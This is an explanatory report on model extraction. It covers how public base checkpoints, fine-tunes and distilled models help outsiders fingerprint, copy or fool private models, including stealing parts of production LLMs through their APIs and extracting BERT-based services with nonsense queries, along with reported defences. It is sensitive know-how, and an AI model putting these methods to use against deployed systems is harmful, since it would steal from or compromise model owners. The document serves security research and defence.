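# Model extraction with the help of public checkpoints, fine-tunes and distilled models

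## What counts as a public artifact of a private model, and what does extraction mean?

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without being able to look inside it. Usually, a company has trained the model, keeps the files on its own servers and sells access through an API, an interface that takes a query and returns an answer. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, says the attacker's goal is to obtain information about the model's architecture and parameters, which the provider wants to keep confidential.

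Many private models have related models that anyone can download. The company may have started from a published model and trained it further. It may have released a smaller model trained to imitate the private one, or several specialised versions of a model it never released. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses the phrase "public artifacts of the oracle". The oracle, which many papers call the "victim", is the private model, and outsiders can only query it. This report uses "public artifact" slightly more broadly, to mean anything openly released that shares weights, design or training signal with the oracle. How much an artifact helps someone copy the oracle depends on what counts as a copy, and the literature uses several definitions.

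### Architecture and parameters

The architecture is the plan of a network, and the parameters are the numbers that training fills in. For the simplest kind of network, in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the architecture as the number of layers and the width of each, and the parameters as all the weights and biases. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) attacks an image classifier with 3072 inputs and 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Those three numbers describe nearly the whole architecture, but the classifier has about 1.2 million parameters.

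Either secret can leak without the other. The last layer of a language model multiplies a hidden vector of length $h$, the model's width, by a matrix with $l$ rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. This produces $l$ logits (raw scores, before conversion to probabilities). Since $l$ is much larger than $h$, at most $h$ logit vectors can be linearly independent, so an outsider can find the width by collecting thousands of them and counting the independent ones. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on the open model Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2048, and got 2047, give or take one. They found widths of 1024 for OpenAI's ada and 2048 for babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the width, and estimated that recovering the whole final matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries.

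According to Shen and colleagues, almost all earlier work on exact weight extraction assumes that the attacker knows the architecture. Their method instead guesses a layer's width, runs the weight recovery with that guess, and looks for signs that it is wrong. If the guess is too wide, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each excess neuron. They report the first end-to-end demonstration on deep networks, though only on fully connected ones that use the ReLU function, $\max(0,x)$. An attacker who knows which public model the oracle was built from can skip most of this, because the architecture is included in the download, and has to guess only the layers that the owner added or altered.

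### What the attacker knows beforehand

Jagielski and colleagues divide an attacker's prior knowledge into three types. *Domain knowledge* concerns the task, such as knowing that shifting or cropping a picture should not change the label an image classifier gives it. *Deployment knowledge* covers the oracle's architecture, training procedure and training data. *Model access* covers how many queries the attacker may make and what the oracle returns. In increasing order of detail, it may return the top label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, all scores, or all logits. Most commercial services return much less than all logits. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that returned full logit vectors, and after they disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google both restricted their APIs further.

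The remark about public artifacts stands under deployment knowledge. A distilled version of the oracle may be available, they write, or the owner may have built the oracle by transfer learning from a public pretrained model, as with many image classifiers and with language models like BERT. (Their example of a distilled version is "OpenAI GPT", with a citation to the GPT-2 paper.)

Public pretrained models are also classed as *domain* knowledge, meaning things an attacker may have because they suit the task. A strong public image model helps anyone train an image classifier, even if the oracle is unrelated to it. The oracle's own ancestor might help for the same reason, and also because the oracle still carries its weights. An experiment that compares an attacker who starts from the right ancestor with one who trains from scratch measures both effects together. Separating them would require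 a third attacker who starts from an equally good but unrelated model.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Write $O$ for the oracle and $\hat{O}$ for the extracted model, the attacker's copy. Jagielski and colleagues define three goals.

*Task accuracy* is the chance that the copy gives the correct answer $y$ to an input $x$ drawn from the task:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\left[\arg\max \hat{O}(x)=y\right]$$

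*Fidelity* is the chance that the copy gives the oracle's answer, right or wrong, on inputs from some distribution $D_F$ of the attacker's choosing:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D_F}\left[S(\hat{O}(x),O(x))\right]$$

Here $S$ measures similarity. They use the simplest measure, which is 1 if both models rank the same label first and 0 otherwise.

*Functional equivalence* requires $\hat{O}(x)=O(x)$ for every possible input $x$, including inputs that look like nothing in the training data.

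An invented example with ten pictures of cats (c) and dogs (d) shows the difference between the first two. The oracle mislabels pictures 5 and 10.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | c | c | c | c | c | d | d | d | d | d | | |
| Oracle | c | c | c | c | d | d | d | d | d | c | 80% | |
| Copy A | c | c | c | c | d | d | d | d | d | c | 80% | 100% |
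| Copy B | c | c | c | c | c | d | d | d | d | d | 100% | 80% |
| Copy C | d | c | c | c | c | c | d | d | d | d | 80% | 60% |

Copy B classifies the pictures more accurately than Copy A but is a worse replica of the oracle. Copy C is exactly as accurate as the oracle but agrees with it on only six of the ten pictures, because the two make mistakes on different pictures. Copy A agrees with the oracle on all ten, but it could still disagree on other pictures, so the table doesn't establish that the two are functionally equivalent.

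Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other. If the oracle has accuracy $a$ and the copy has accuracy $b$, both are right on at least $a+b-1$ of the inputs, so fidelity is at least $a+b-1$. It is at most $1-|a-b|$. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate will therefore agree at least 90% of the time, even if they share nothing but the task. A fidelity of 92% between them is only two points above that minimum, so it is weak evidence of successful copying.

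Which number matters depends on the attacker's purpose. In a companion essay, *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’*, Jagielski and Papernot (2020) distinguish an attacker who wants to stop paying for the API from one who wants to study the oracle before attacking it some other way. The first would choose Copy B, while the second would choose Copy A because an input that fools a faithful copy will probably fool the oracle too.

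The number of queries needed also differs. Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy with 95.82% accuracy using unlabelled photographs of house numbers and only 250 answers from the oracle, which had 97.36% accuracy itself. For functional equivalence, they used much smaller networks, with one hidden layer, and solved for the weights directly. Extracting a network of 50,000 parameters took about 600,000 queries, each answered with double-precision logits, and the copy matched the oracle on all 10,000 test digits. They also prove that some networks are impractical to extract. When each input can take 256 values, there are networks of width $3k$ whose extraction takes on the order of $256^k$ queries, which is about four billion for a width of 12. These networks are active only in a tiny part of the input space, and trained networks need not be like this.

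Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an attacker could reach functional equivalence just by imitating the oracle's training closely enough. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and gave the attacker the same data and training procedure as the oracle. The copy agreed with the oracle on 93.7% of test pictures when they shared both the random starting weights and the order of training examples, 93.1% when they shared only the starting weights, and 93.4% when they shared neither. On uniformly random inputs, agreement was at most 65.7%. Sharing the starting weights therefore had no visible effect on fidelity in this test. But those weights were random and the problem was small, with test accuracy of about 90%. A checkpoint (a saved set of weights) from a long pretraining run holds much more information than a random seed.

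Sources use these terms differently. Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" for what this report calls functional equivalence. NIST describes a functionally equivalent model as one with "similar performance" on the task, which is closer to accuracy. It also credits Jagielski and colleagues with showing that extracting such a model is NP-hard (roughly, intractable in the worst case), but their theorem is about checking whether two networks with known weights are equivalent.

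Extraction attacks on large language models mostly don't aim for the strictest goal, complete parameter recovery, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) consider impractical at billions of parameters. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, they define extraction as training a surrogate on the target's answers to a set of prompts. Label agreement also has no obvious counterpart when the answer is a page of prose, so anyone who claims that one chatbot "copies" another needs to state what they compared.

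### How two models come to be related

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a developer trains a network on a large and general body of data to produce a base model. This stage is expensive, and developers often publish the base model's checkpoint so that others can build on it.

Fine-tuning continues a base model's training on a smaller dataset for a narrower task. In the simplest arrangement, the owner copies the base's early layers (the "encoder"), which turn an input into a vector of features, and adds a new output layer (the "head"). Training then adjusts only the head while the encoder stays frozen. *Gecko* (2026), a system built around this split, tests a public ResNet50v2 image encoder under a private head of one layer. That version reached 95.48% accuracy, against 94.54% for a model made by ordinary transfer learning from the same backbone, so the public encoder did not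 appear to reduce accuracy.

The owner can also leave the encoder trainable, so that training starts from the published weights and updates some or all of them to fit the new data. BERT models are usually fine-tuned this way, and Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, assume that the oracle and the attacker's model are each fine-tuned from a pretrained language model. The weight difference, $\Delta = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, contains every change that fine-tuning made to the shared layers.

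LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters by restricting the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights to a low-rank matrix. The base matrix $W_0$ stays fixed and training adjusts two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the new weights are $W_0 + BA$. For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, they have 65,536 entries in total, about 0.4% as many, and their product has rank at most 8. The pair $B$ and $A$ is called the adapter, and an owner can publish it separately or add the product $BA$ to the base weights before release.

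Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, on a set of inputs, without copying the teacher's weights. When the outputs are probabilities, the developer often softens them first with a "temperature" $T$, raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. At $T=2$, the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, which gives the student more to learn from the teacher's second and third choices. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and have a different architecture. Most learning-based extraction is distillation carried out by someone other than the teacher's owner.

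From here on, "teacher" means the private model and "student" means the model trained to imitate it, as in work on distillation against commercial models. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses the words the opposite way, calling the public pretrained model the teacher and the private model built on it the student. This report calls the public starting point of a fine-tuned model its base.

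### Why outputs alone cannot return the weights

If the oracle is a ReLU network, an attacker could not determine its actual weights even with unlimited queries and perfect arithmetic. A single neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weight $v$ contributes $v\cdot\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$ to the next layer. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by any positive number $c$ and dividing $v$ by $c$ leaves this contribution unchanged for every input. For example, a neuron with incoming weights 2 and −1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3 turns the input (1, 1) into 6, as does one with incoming weights 4 and −2, bias 2 and outgoing weight 1.5.

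The order of the neurons is equally arbitrary. If the owner shuffles the neurons in a layer along with their connections, the output stays the same, and a layer of 256 neurons has more than $10^{506}$ orderings. Canales-Martínez and colleagues call such changes "invisible to any black-box attack". Jagielski and colleagues therefore treat exact extraction, with every weight identical, as a straw man. At best, an attacker can use outputs to identify the family of networks that compute the same function.

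In favourable cases, a network's outputs determine its hidden-layer weights up to scaling and reordering. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the places where a ReLU network's output bends determine these weights and the architecture. The theorem requires some conditions on how those places intersect and excludes a set of exceptional networks. Scaling cannot change the sign of a neuron's weights, because the factor $c$ has to be positive, so an attack must also recover the signs. For some years this step took the most computation. An earlier attack had to try up to $2^{256}$ combinations of signs for a layer of 256 neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs for all eight layers of their classifier in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

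Language models have their own symmetry. If $g(p)$ is the hidden vector for a prompt $p$ and $W$ is the final matrix, the logits are $Wg(p)$. For any invertible matrix $G$, the pair $WG$ and $G^{-1}g(p)$ gives the same logits. Carlini and colleagues' attack therefore returns $WG$ for some unknown $G$, and they prove that every attack on the logits of a standard transformer leaves some such ambiguity. The model's last normalisation step puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, which according to *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) narrows $G$ from any invertible matrix to an orthogonal one (a rotation or reflection). By Carlini and colleagues' count, this halves the unknown numbers in $G$ from $h^2$ to about $h^2/2$, where $h$ is the model's width, leaving about two million at a width of 2048.

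All of these arguments assume that the attacker has only outputs to go on. A public checkpoint removes the assumption. The published file lists the neurons in a particular order and at a particular scale, and fine-tuning starts from there. If the encoder stayed frozen, the oracle contains the published numbers unchanged, and Chen and colleagues point out that whoever identifies the base recovers those layers without effort. The head then loses its ambiguity as well. Collect the known feature vectors for many inputs as the columns of a matrix $H$, and the oracle's logits for the same inputs as the columns of $Q$. Then $Q=WH$ with only $W$ unknown, and once $H$ contains $h$ independent columns a single $W$ fits. There is no room for $G$, because a change of basis would have to alter features that are already public. (If the API returns probabilities, one small freedom survives: adding the same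 vector to every row of $W$ raises all logits equally and leaves the probabilities as they were.)

When the encoder is trainable, every weight may differ from the base, and the oracle's outputs are still compatible with countless reordered and rescaled networks. The base gives the attacker a reason to prefer one of them. If fine-tuning changed the weights only a little, each neuron in the oracle is still close to the neuron at the same position in the base, while a reordered network would be far away. This argument only shows which region of weight space is a plausible place to search, and the attacker must still find the weight difference.

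### Three relations between a public and a private model

The most studied arrangement is a *public base under a private model*. The two models have the same architecture in most of their layers. The weights in those layers are identical where the owner froze them and similar where the owner fine-tuned them. The attacker first has to identify the base.

A *public student of a private teacher* may share neither weights nor architecture with the oracle. It reproduces the teacher's behaviour on the inputs the developer used for distillation, as far as its smaller capacity allows. On other inputs, its answers depend as much on its own pretraining as on the teacher, and its accuracy alone is not enough to tell which influence is responsible.

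*Public fine-tunes of an unreleased base* reverse the first arrangement, and Jagielski and colleagues do not list them. Each published model $i$ has weights $W_i = W_0 + \Delta_i$, where $W_0$ is the same secret base. Each additional fine-tune adds an equation but also a new unknown, so having more of them does not by itself help the attacker. The attacker can recover $W_0$ only if they know something else about the differences $\Delta_i$, for example that they are small, or that they have low rank because LoRA produced them.

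## How can an outsider tell which public checkpoint a private model was built on?

A public base helps an attacker only if they know which one the private model was built on. For example, to recover a private head by solving $Q=WH$, the attacker needs the features $H$ from the right public encoder. If the features come from the wrong encoder and there are more inputs than features, generally no matrix $W$ will reproduce the oracle's logits $Q$. An attacker could therefore identify the base by trying each public encoder and keeping the one for which the equation has a solution. This test would require full logits and a frozen encoder, but the published tests require less.

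The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) lists three studies of attacks on models built by transfer learning. All three assume that the attacker knows the base checkpoint and that fine-tuning has not changed its encoder much, so in practice an attacker has to check both assumptions.

An outsider usually has only a few checkpoints to consider, because few are worth building on. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) points out that Google's cloud service offered customers only InceptionV3 and some versions of MobileNet for image classification. The attacker can therefore pick from a list of downloads instead of reconstructing an unknown encoder.

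### A fingerprint image for each candidate

Wang and colleagues study owners who replace only the last layer of a public image model and freeze all the copied layers, only the early ones, or none. Freezing is attractive when data is scarce. With ten photographs of each of 65 people, a model built on the public network VGG-Face reached 93.47% accuracy, while the same architecture trained from random weights did little better than guessing.

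If all the copied layers are frozen, the private model's scores for an image $x$ are

$$S(x)=W\,T(x)+b$$

where $T$ is the public encoder and $W$ and $b$ are the private weights and biases of the last layer. The attacker has $T$ and can search, by gradient descent on the pixels, for an image with $T(x)=0$. That image removes $W$ from the equation and leaves only $b$. In the models that Wang and colleagues built, the biases were nearly equal across classes, so the private model gave every class about the same score. If the private model rests on some other base, the same image produces ordinary features and an ordinary, lopsided answer.

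They measured the lopsidedness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for wealth. It is 0 when all classes have equal shares and approaches 1 when one class has everything. Five of their seven test models had 17 classes, for which the maximum is 16/17, or 0.941. Ordinary test images gave coefficients between 0.648 and 0.999, with a median of 0.941. Fingerprint images made for the right base gave at most 0.058, averaged over ten images, and those made for a wrong base gave at least 0.443. The method also distinguished two releases of InceptionV3 that differ only in their weights.

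The test needs the scores for all classes, and it works only if the owner froze all the copied layers. The coefficient never fell below 0.839 for a traffic-sign model with 10 of 16 layers frozen or for a flower model with none frozen. A high value for every candidate can therefore mean either that the base is missing from the list or that the owner retrained some of the copied layers. The only protection against false positives is a cutoff of 0.1, which Wang and colleagues chose after looking at 49 pairs of private and candidate models. They give no error rate for it.

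### What knowledge of the base made possible

Wang and colleagues wanted to fool the private model, and they did not need to copy it first. Each layer of a network receives only what the layer before it passes on. Suppose the attacker alters a photograph of person A until the last frozen layer produces the same values as it does for a photograph of person B. The private model must then answer "B", whatever its later layers contain. The attacker can compute the alteration on the public base alone:

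$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert T_K(x')-T_K(x_B)\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x_A)<P$$

Here $T_K$ is the output of layer $K$, $d$ measures how visibly the picture has changed, and $P$ is the change the attacker allows. They tried this on 1,000 random image pairs for each of four private models.

| Task | Layers frozen | Model's accuracy | Attacker's chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
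| Faces | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 95.59% | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The tasks differ in more than the number of frozen layers, so the table does not isolate the effect of freezing. But in the face and traffic-sign models, the attack worked best when aimed at the last frozen layer. A conventional attack computed on the base model's own classification fooled the private models less than 0.3% of the time.

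They then followed the official tutorials of three machine-learning services and libraries, and attacked the resulting models. Google Cloud ML's tutorial froze InceptionV3 by default. The matching fingerprint gave a coefficient of 0.061, while the others gave more than 0.4. The attack produced the chosen label in 96.5% of attempts. Microsoft's CNTK tutorial retrained all layers by default, so they switched it to a frozen VGG16, and the attack's success rate was 99.4%. With PyTorch's tutorial and frozen layers, the success rate was 88.0%. They did not attack any customer's system, and they shared the results with researchers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook before publication.

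With PyTorch, Wang and colleagues also retrained every layer, and the attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time. They attribute this to a short training run at a low learning rate, which left the weights close to the base. The contrast with the flower model is smaller than it looks, because the PyTorch task had only two classes, ants and bees, so any mistake was the one the attacker wanted. The fair comparison is with the flower model's 37.25%, not its 1.1%. Even so, an owner can evidently retrain every layer and change the weights very little.

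Wang and colleagues propose three countermeasures. First, an owner can delete random pixels from each incoming image and take a majority vote over three tries. On faces, deleting about 40% of the pixels cut the attacker's chosen-label rate to 30.3% but also reduced accuracy to 91.4%. On irises, deleting only 2% reduced accuracy to 51.93%. Second, the owner can retrain the copied layers while requiring their outputs to differ from the base's by some minimum distance. This lowered the face model's accuracy from 98.55% to 95.69% and the chosen-label rate from 92.6% to 30.87%, though the attacker could still cause an error of some kind in 91.45% of attempts. Retraining also hid the base, since the right fingerprint images now gave coefficients above 0.98, but it took two hours, compared with minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. Third, they propose a vote among models built on different bases, which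 they did not test.

### Pairs of images with the same features

Many services return only the top label, which is not enough for the Gini test. The fingerprinting method of Chen and colleagues works with top labels, and the attacker applies it for each candidate base.

1. Take a real photograph $x$ and a blank grey image. Adjust the grey image's pixels by gradient descent, for 30,000 steps, until the candidate's encoder $F$ produces nearly the same features for both:

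$$x'=\arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\lVert F(\tilde{x})-F(x)\rVert_2$$

2. Check that the candidate itself puts $x$ and $x'$ in the same class, and start again if it doesn't. When the features come from a deep layer, $x'$ usually looks like patterned noise.
3. Send both images to the private model and record whether the two labels agree.
4. Repeat with more photographs. The candidate with the highest share of agreeing pairs is the answer, unless that share falls below a threshold, in which case the method returns no answer.

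If the private model contains $F$, its head receives nearly the same vector for both images and will nearly always give them the same label, whatever the head's design. The attacker did not optimise the pair for other encoders, which will generally extract different features from the photograph and the noise, so the labels would match only by chance. The attacker makes the pairs offline and can reuse them against any number of private models.

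Chen and colleagues built 126 private models with frozen encoders, using seven bases, six datasets and three head designs. The number of queries below is the total for all seven candidates.

| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Correct base | Answers passing the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 of 126 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 106 of 126 | 0 |
| 10 | 140 | 120 of 126 | 32 |
| 20 | 280 | 123 of 126 | 97 |
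| 50 | 700 | 126 of 126 | 125 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 126 of 126 | 126 |

So a few hundred queries are enough if the true base is on the list. Chen and colleagues also tested the method on 18 private models built on GoogLeNet, which they had left off the list. It correctly returned no answer for 13 of them and named a wrong base for 5, a false-positive rate of 28%. It also named a base for 5 of 36 models trained from scratch, a rate of 14%. These false-positive rates matter more than the perfect score on listed bases to anyone who wants to accuse an owner of having used a particular base.

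False matches arise because a private model may sort all unfamiliar images into one class. They are most common when there are few classes. Pairs made for VGG19 agreed 66% to 86% of the time on dog-or-cat models built on VGG16, but only 4% to 13% of the time on models with 100 classes. The stricter rule in the table's last column discards all matches on the most frequent label and requires at least seven others. Chen and colleagues prove that a model which assigns its inputs to classes at random would pass with a probability below 1%. In their tests, every answer that passed was correct, even when they started from random noise instead of photographs, but with noise only 41 of 126 answers passed at 100 pairs. The proof does not cover a private model with a sensible encoder that is missing from the list.

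Accuracy generally falls as the owner retrains more of the encoder. Chen and colleagues divided each encoder into blocks and retrained the last one to five of them. The margin between the right base and the runner-up shrank most for ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. These networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales features using running averages of the training data, and new data shifts those averages. The decline was not steady. For four and five blocks, they lowered the learning rate from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$, which moved the weights less and, they suggest, may have made identification easier again. As in the PyTorch result, how far the features have moved seems to matter more than how many layers the owner retrained.

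The method identified all 126 bases when the owner had removed the encoder's last block and frozen the rest without disclosing it, but only 83 when two blocks had been removed. Closely related bases on the list are hard to tell apart. When the method had to choose between a clean base and a version of it fine-tuned to contain a backdoor (a hidden trigger for wrong answers), it chose correctly for 19 of 27 models built on a backdoored base and 15 of 27 built on a clean one.

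In a test with 21 private models, the method identified every model's base when no defence was used. Randomly cropping each incoming image reduced the number of correct identifications to 13, but also lowered the models' average accuracy from 77.5% to 72.3%. Retraining the models to be further from their bases, a defence Wang and colleagues had proposed, reduced the number to 7 with no loss of accuracy (79.1%). Random guessing among the seven possible bases would be right for 3 models on average.

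Chen and colleagues found that identifying the base of a private model helped with copying it. They took four private classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, built on AlexNet, ResNet18, VGG16 and VGG19. They queried each classifier with images from a similar dataset, kept only the top labels, and trained one copy from each of the four bases and one from scratch. From about 10,000 queries upwards, the copy that started from the private classifier's own base had the highest accuracy and fidelity, and using a different head design made little difference. Comparing the right base with other bases and with training from scratch comes close to separating the benefit of the right base from the benefit of any good pretrained model. Differences in the general quality of the bases may explain some of the results, but not AlexNet's advantage in copying the AlexNet-based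 classifier, because AlexNet is the weakest image classifier of the four.

### Language models, from their answers alone

Chen and colleagues expected their strategy to work on language models too, but tested it only on images. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses no optimised inputs. Its intended use is in licence disputes, such as when a startup fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained its own from scratch, but an attacker could use the same test.

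The tester sends $T$ random prompts to the private model $g$ and to a candidate base $f$, and compares only the first token of each answer. Prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", are useless because most models would agree on them. The similarity $\mu$ is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match. No fixed value of $\mu$ proves descent, since heavy fine-tuning lowers it and unrelated models agree on some prompts too. The tester therefore also measures the similarity $\mu_i$ between $g$ and each of several control models, which are comparable to $f$ but cannot be ancestors of $g$. The tester concludes that $f$ is the base only if $\mu$ is significantly higher than every $\mu_i$. The Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons keeps the total risk of a false match at 5%.

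Suppose $g$ agrees with $f$ on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 45%. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine with 300 prompts, but only about one time in 19,000 with 3,000 prompts.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on over 600 models from the sharing site Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the bases it identified were correct (precision), and it found the base of 80% to 90% of the derived models (recall). They got similar results with 500 prompts per model by choosing prompts on which the candidates disagree most.

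On the benchmark of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Additional prompts reveal finer similarities, some of which have causes other than descent, such as overlapping training data. The 5% guarantee covers only the claim that $g$ resembles $f$ more than it resembles the controls. Whether this implies descent depends on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on the benchmark of larger general-purpose models and below 10% on the more varied one.

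In 7% of cases on one benchmark and 11% on the other, another model resembled the derived model more than its true base did, and using more prompts will not fix this. Heavy fine-tuning can also make the test fail. Nikolić and colleagues did not study owners who deliberately distort a model's answers to hide its origin. They also ran all the models on their own machines, whereas the provider of a commercial chatbot may add hidden instructions to each prompt or filter the answers. It is therefore unclear how well the test works on a large commercial model.

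Several candidate models may be relatives of the private one, for instance a base and its other fine-tunes, so *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of models. The procedure tests whether any candidate is significantly more similar to the target than expected, moves such a candidate into the set, and repeats until no remaining candidate passes the test. The set is guaranteed to contain all true relatives with at least a chosen probability. This limits the risk of missing a relative but does not by itself limit the risk of accusing an unrelated model.

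### Language models, with the weights in hand

Someone who has both sets of weights can get stronger guarantees. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models began training from independent random weights in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They count two fine-tunes of one base as related, even if nobody has released the base, but count a distilled model as unrelated to the model it learned from, because distillation passes on answers and not weights.

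One exact test for whether two models are related uses the arbitrary order of neurons. Before training, the hidden neurons of a layer are interchangeable, and the usual training methods treat them alike. Shuffling the neurons of one model should therefore make it neither more nor less similar to an unrelated model. But if one model descends from the other, neuron 17 in the first still resembles neuron 17 in the second, and shuffling destroys the resemblance. The tester compares the real similarity with that of, say, 99 shuffled versions. If the real similarity is higher than all 99, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that unrelated models would produce this result only 1% of the time, whatever data their developers used. A faster version pairs each neuron with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the pairing follows the original order.

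Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture, and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of these pairs was Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and Llemma, a mathematics model derived from it through training on 750 billion more tokens. The faster version of the tests gave p-values for related pairs too small for a 64-bit number to hold.

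An owner can defeat this test by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning, which leaves every output unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for layers like Llama's, in which two matrices feed the same hidden neurons and the layer multiplies their results neuron by neuron. They conjecture that shuffling the two matrices differently would change the outputs. The test pairs up the neurons of the two models twice, once using each matrix's results, and checks whether the pairings agree. It still detected the relation after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, and it can locate shared parts in models with different architectures.

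This sturdier test has no proven false-positive rate. On 141 unrelated pairs, its values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would be. A harder check used two models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The test gave four values during training. Three were unremarkable, but the other was 0.027, so a tester using a 5% cutoff would have concluded that the models were related.

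Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' output probabilities. By that measure, the first Llama, which they count as independent of Llama 2, was closer to Llama 2 than any of the four Llama 2 fine-tunes they list were. No fixed cutoff on output similarity could have sorted those models correctly. The result shows how closely two separately trained models can agree. It doesn't refute Nikolić and colleagues, who use controls for this reason.

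An outsider with only API access has no weights to compare, so weight tests work on a private model only if its weights leak, as happened with Mistral's Miqu-70B. Zhu and colleagues, who cite Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, on the model's origin, tested the leaked weights against those of Llama 2-70B. The p-value was again too small to represent, while two other models with the same architecture gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. The test cannot tell whether one model derives from the other or both derive from a third, but Llama 2 was the open-weight model of the two, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that Miqu derives from it. Because the test used leaked weights, the case does not show that anyone could have traced Miqu through its answers.

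## How much does a shared checkpoint help in copying a fine-tuned language model?

An attacker who knows the base can start the copy from the same weights the oracle started from. In the fingerprinting study's tests on image classifiers, the copies that started from the oracle's base performed best. In the classic experiment on language models, *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna and colleagues started both the oracle and the copy from BERT, a public checkpoint that Google released in 2018. The prices and accuracies are out of date, but the control experiments are less dated because they change the attacker's starting point while keeping the oracle the same.

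### Copying BERT with nonsense

BERT turns a text into a sequence of vectors, each of which depends on the whole text. Krishna and colleagues built an oracle for each of four tasks by adding a new head to BERT-large, the 24-layer version, and training all the weights at a low learning rate. In SST2, the model classifies a sentence as positive or negative. In MNLI, it classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it marks the words in a paragraph that answer a question, and in BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a paragraph.

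The attacker also had BERT-large, but no examples of the task. Some queries were random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary, and others were real Wikipedia sentences or paragraphs. For MNLI, which needs two sentences, the attacker made the second by replacing three words in the first. For SQuAD and BoolQ, which need a paragraph and a question, the attacker made the question by drawing random words from the paragraph and putting a question word in front. One question was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?", and the oracle's answer was "Alumni terrestrial the of of roads Kashyap". The attacker then fine-tuned BERT-large on the collected answers.

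The table gives accuracy on real inputs. For SQuAD it gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Oracle | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |
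| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |
| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | not reported | 72.7% |

The attacker sent as many queries as the oracle had training examples, except in the last row. The costs are rough because Google's price list covered only one of the four tasks, sentiment analysis.

The copies did much better on SST2 and SQuAD than on MNLI and BoolQ. The MNLI copies were eight to ten points less accurate than the oracle. The cheaper BoolQ copy was less than five points more accurate than always giving the more common answer, which is right for 62.1% of the questions. Accuracy changed little when the oracle returned only its top label, without scores. The Wikipedia copies still reached 91.3% on SST2, 77.1% on MNLI and 66.0% on BoolQ.

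More queries helped some tasks more than others. With random words, the SQuAD copy rose from 60.6 F1 at a tenth of the standard number of queries to 85.8 at ten times the standard number, while the MNLI copies never reached 80%. The MNLI results also depended heavily on how the attacker built the queries. The copy reached 77.8% with the three-word replacement but only 52.0% with pairs of unrelated Wikipedia sentences. Unrelated sentences hardly ever imply one another, so the oracle almost always returned "neutral" or "contradiction", and the copy had little to learn from.

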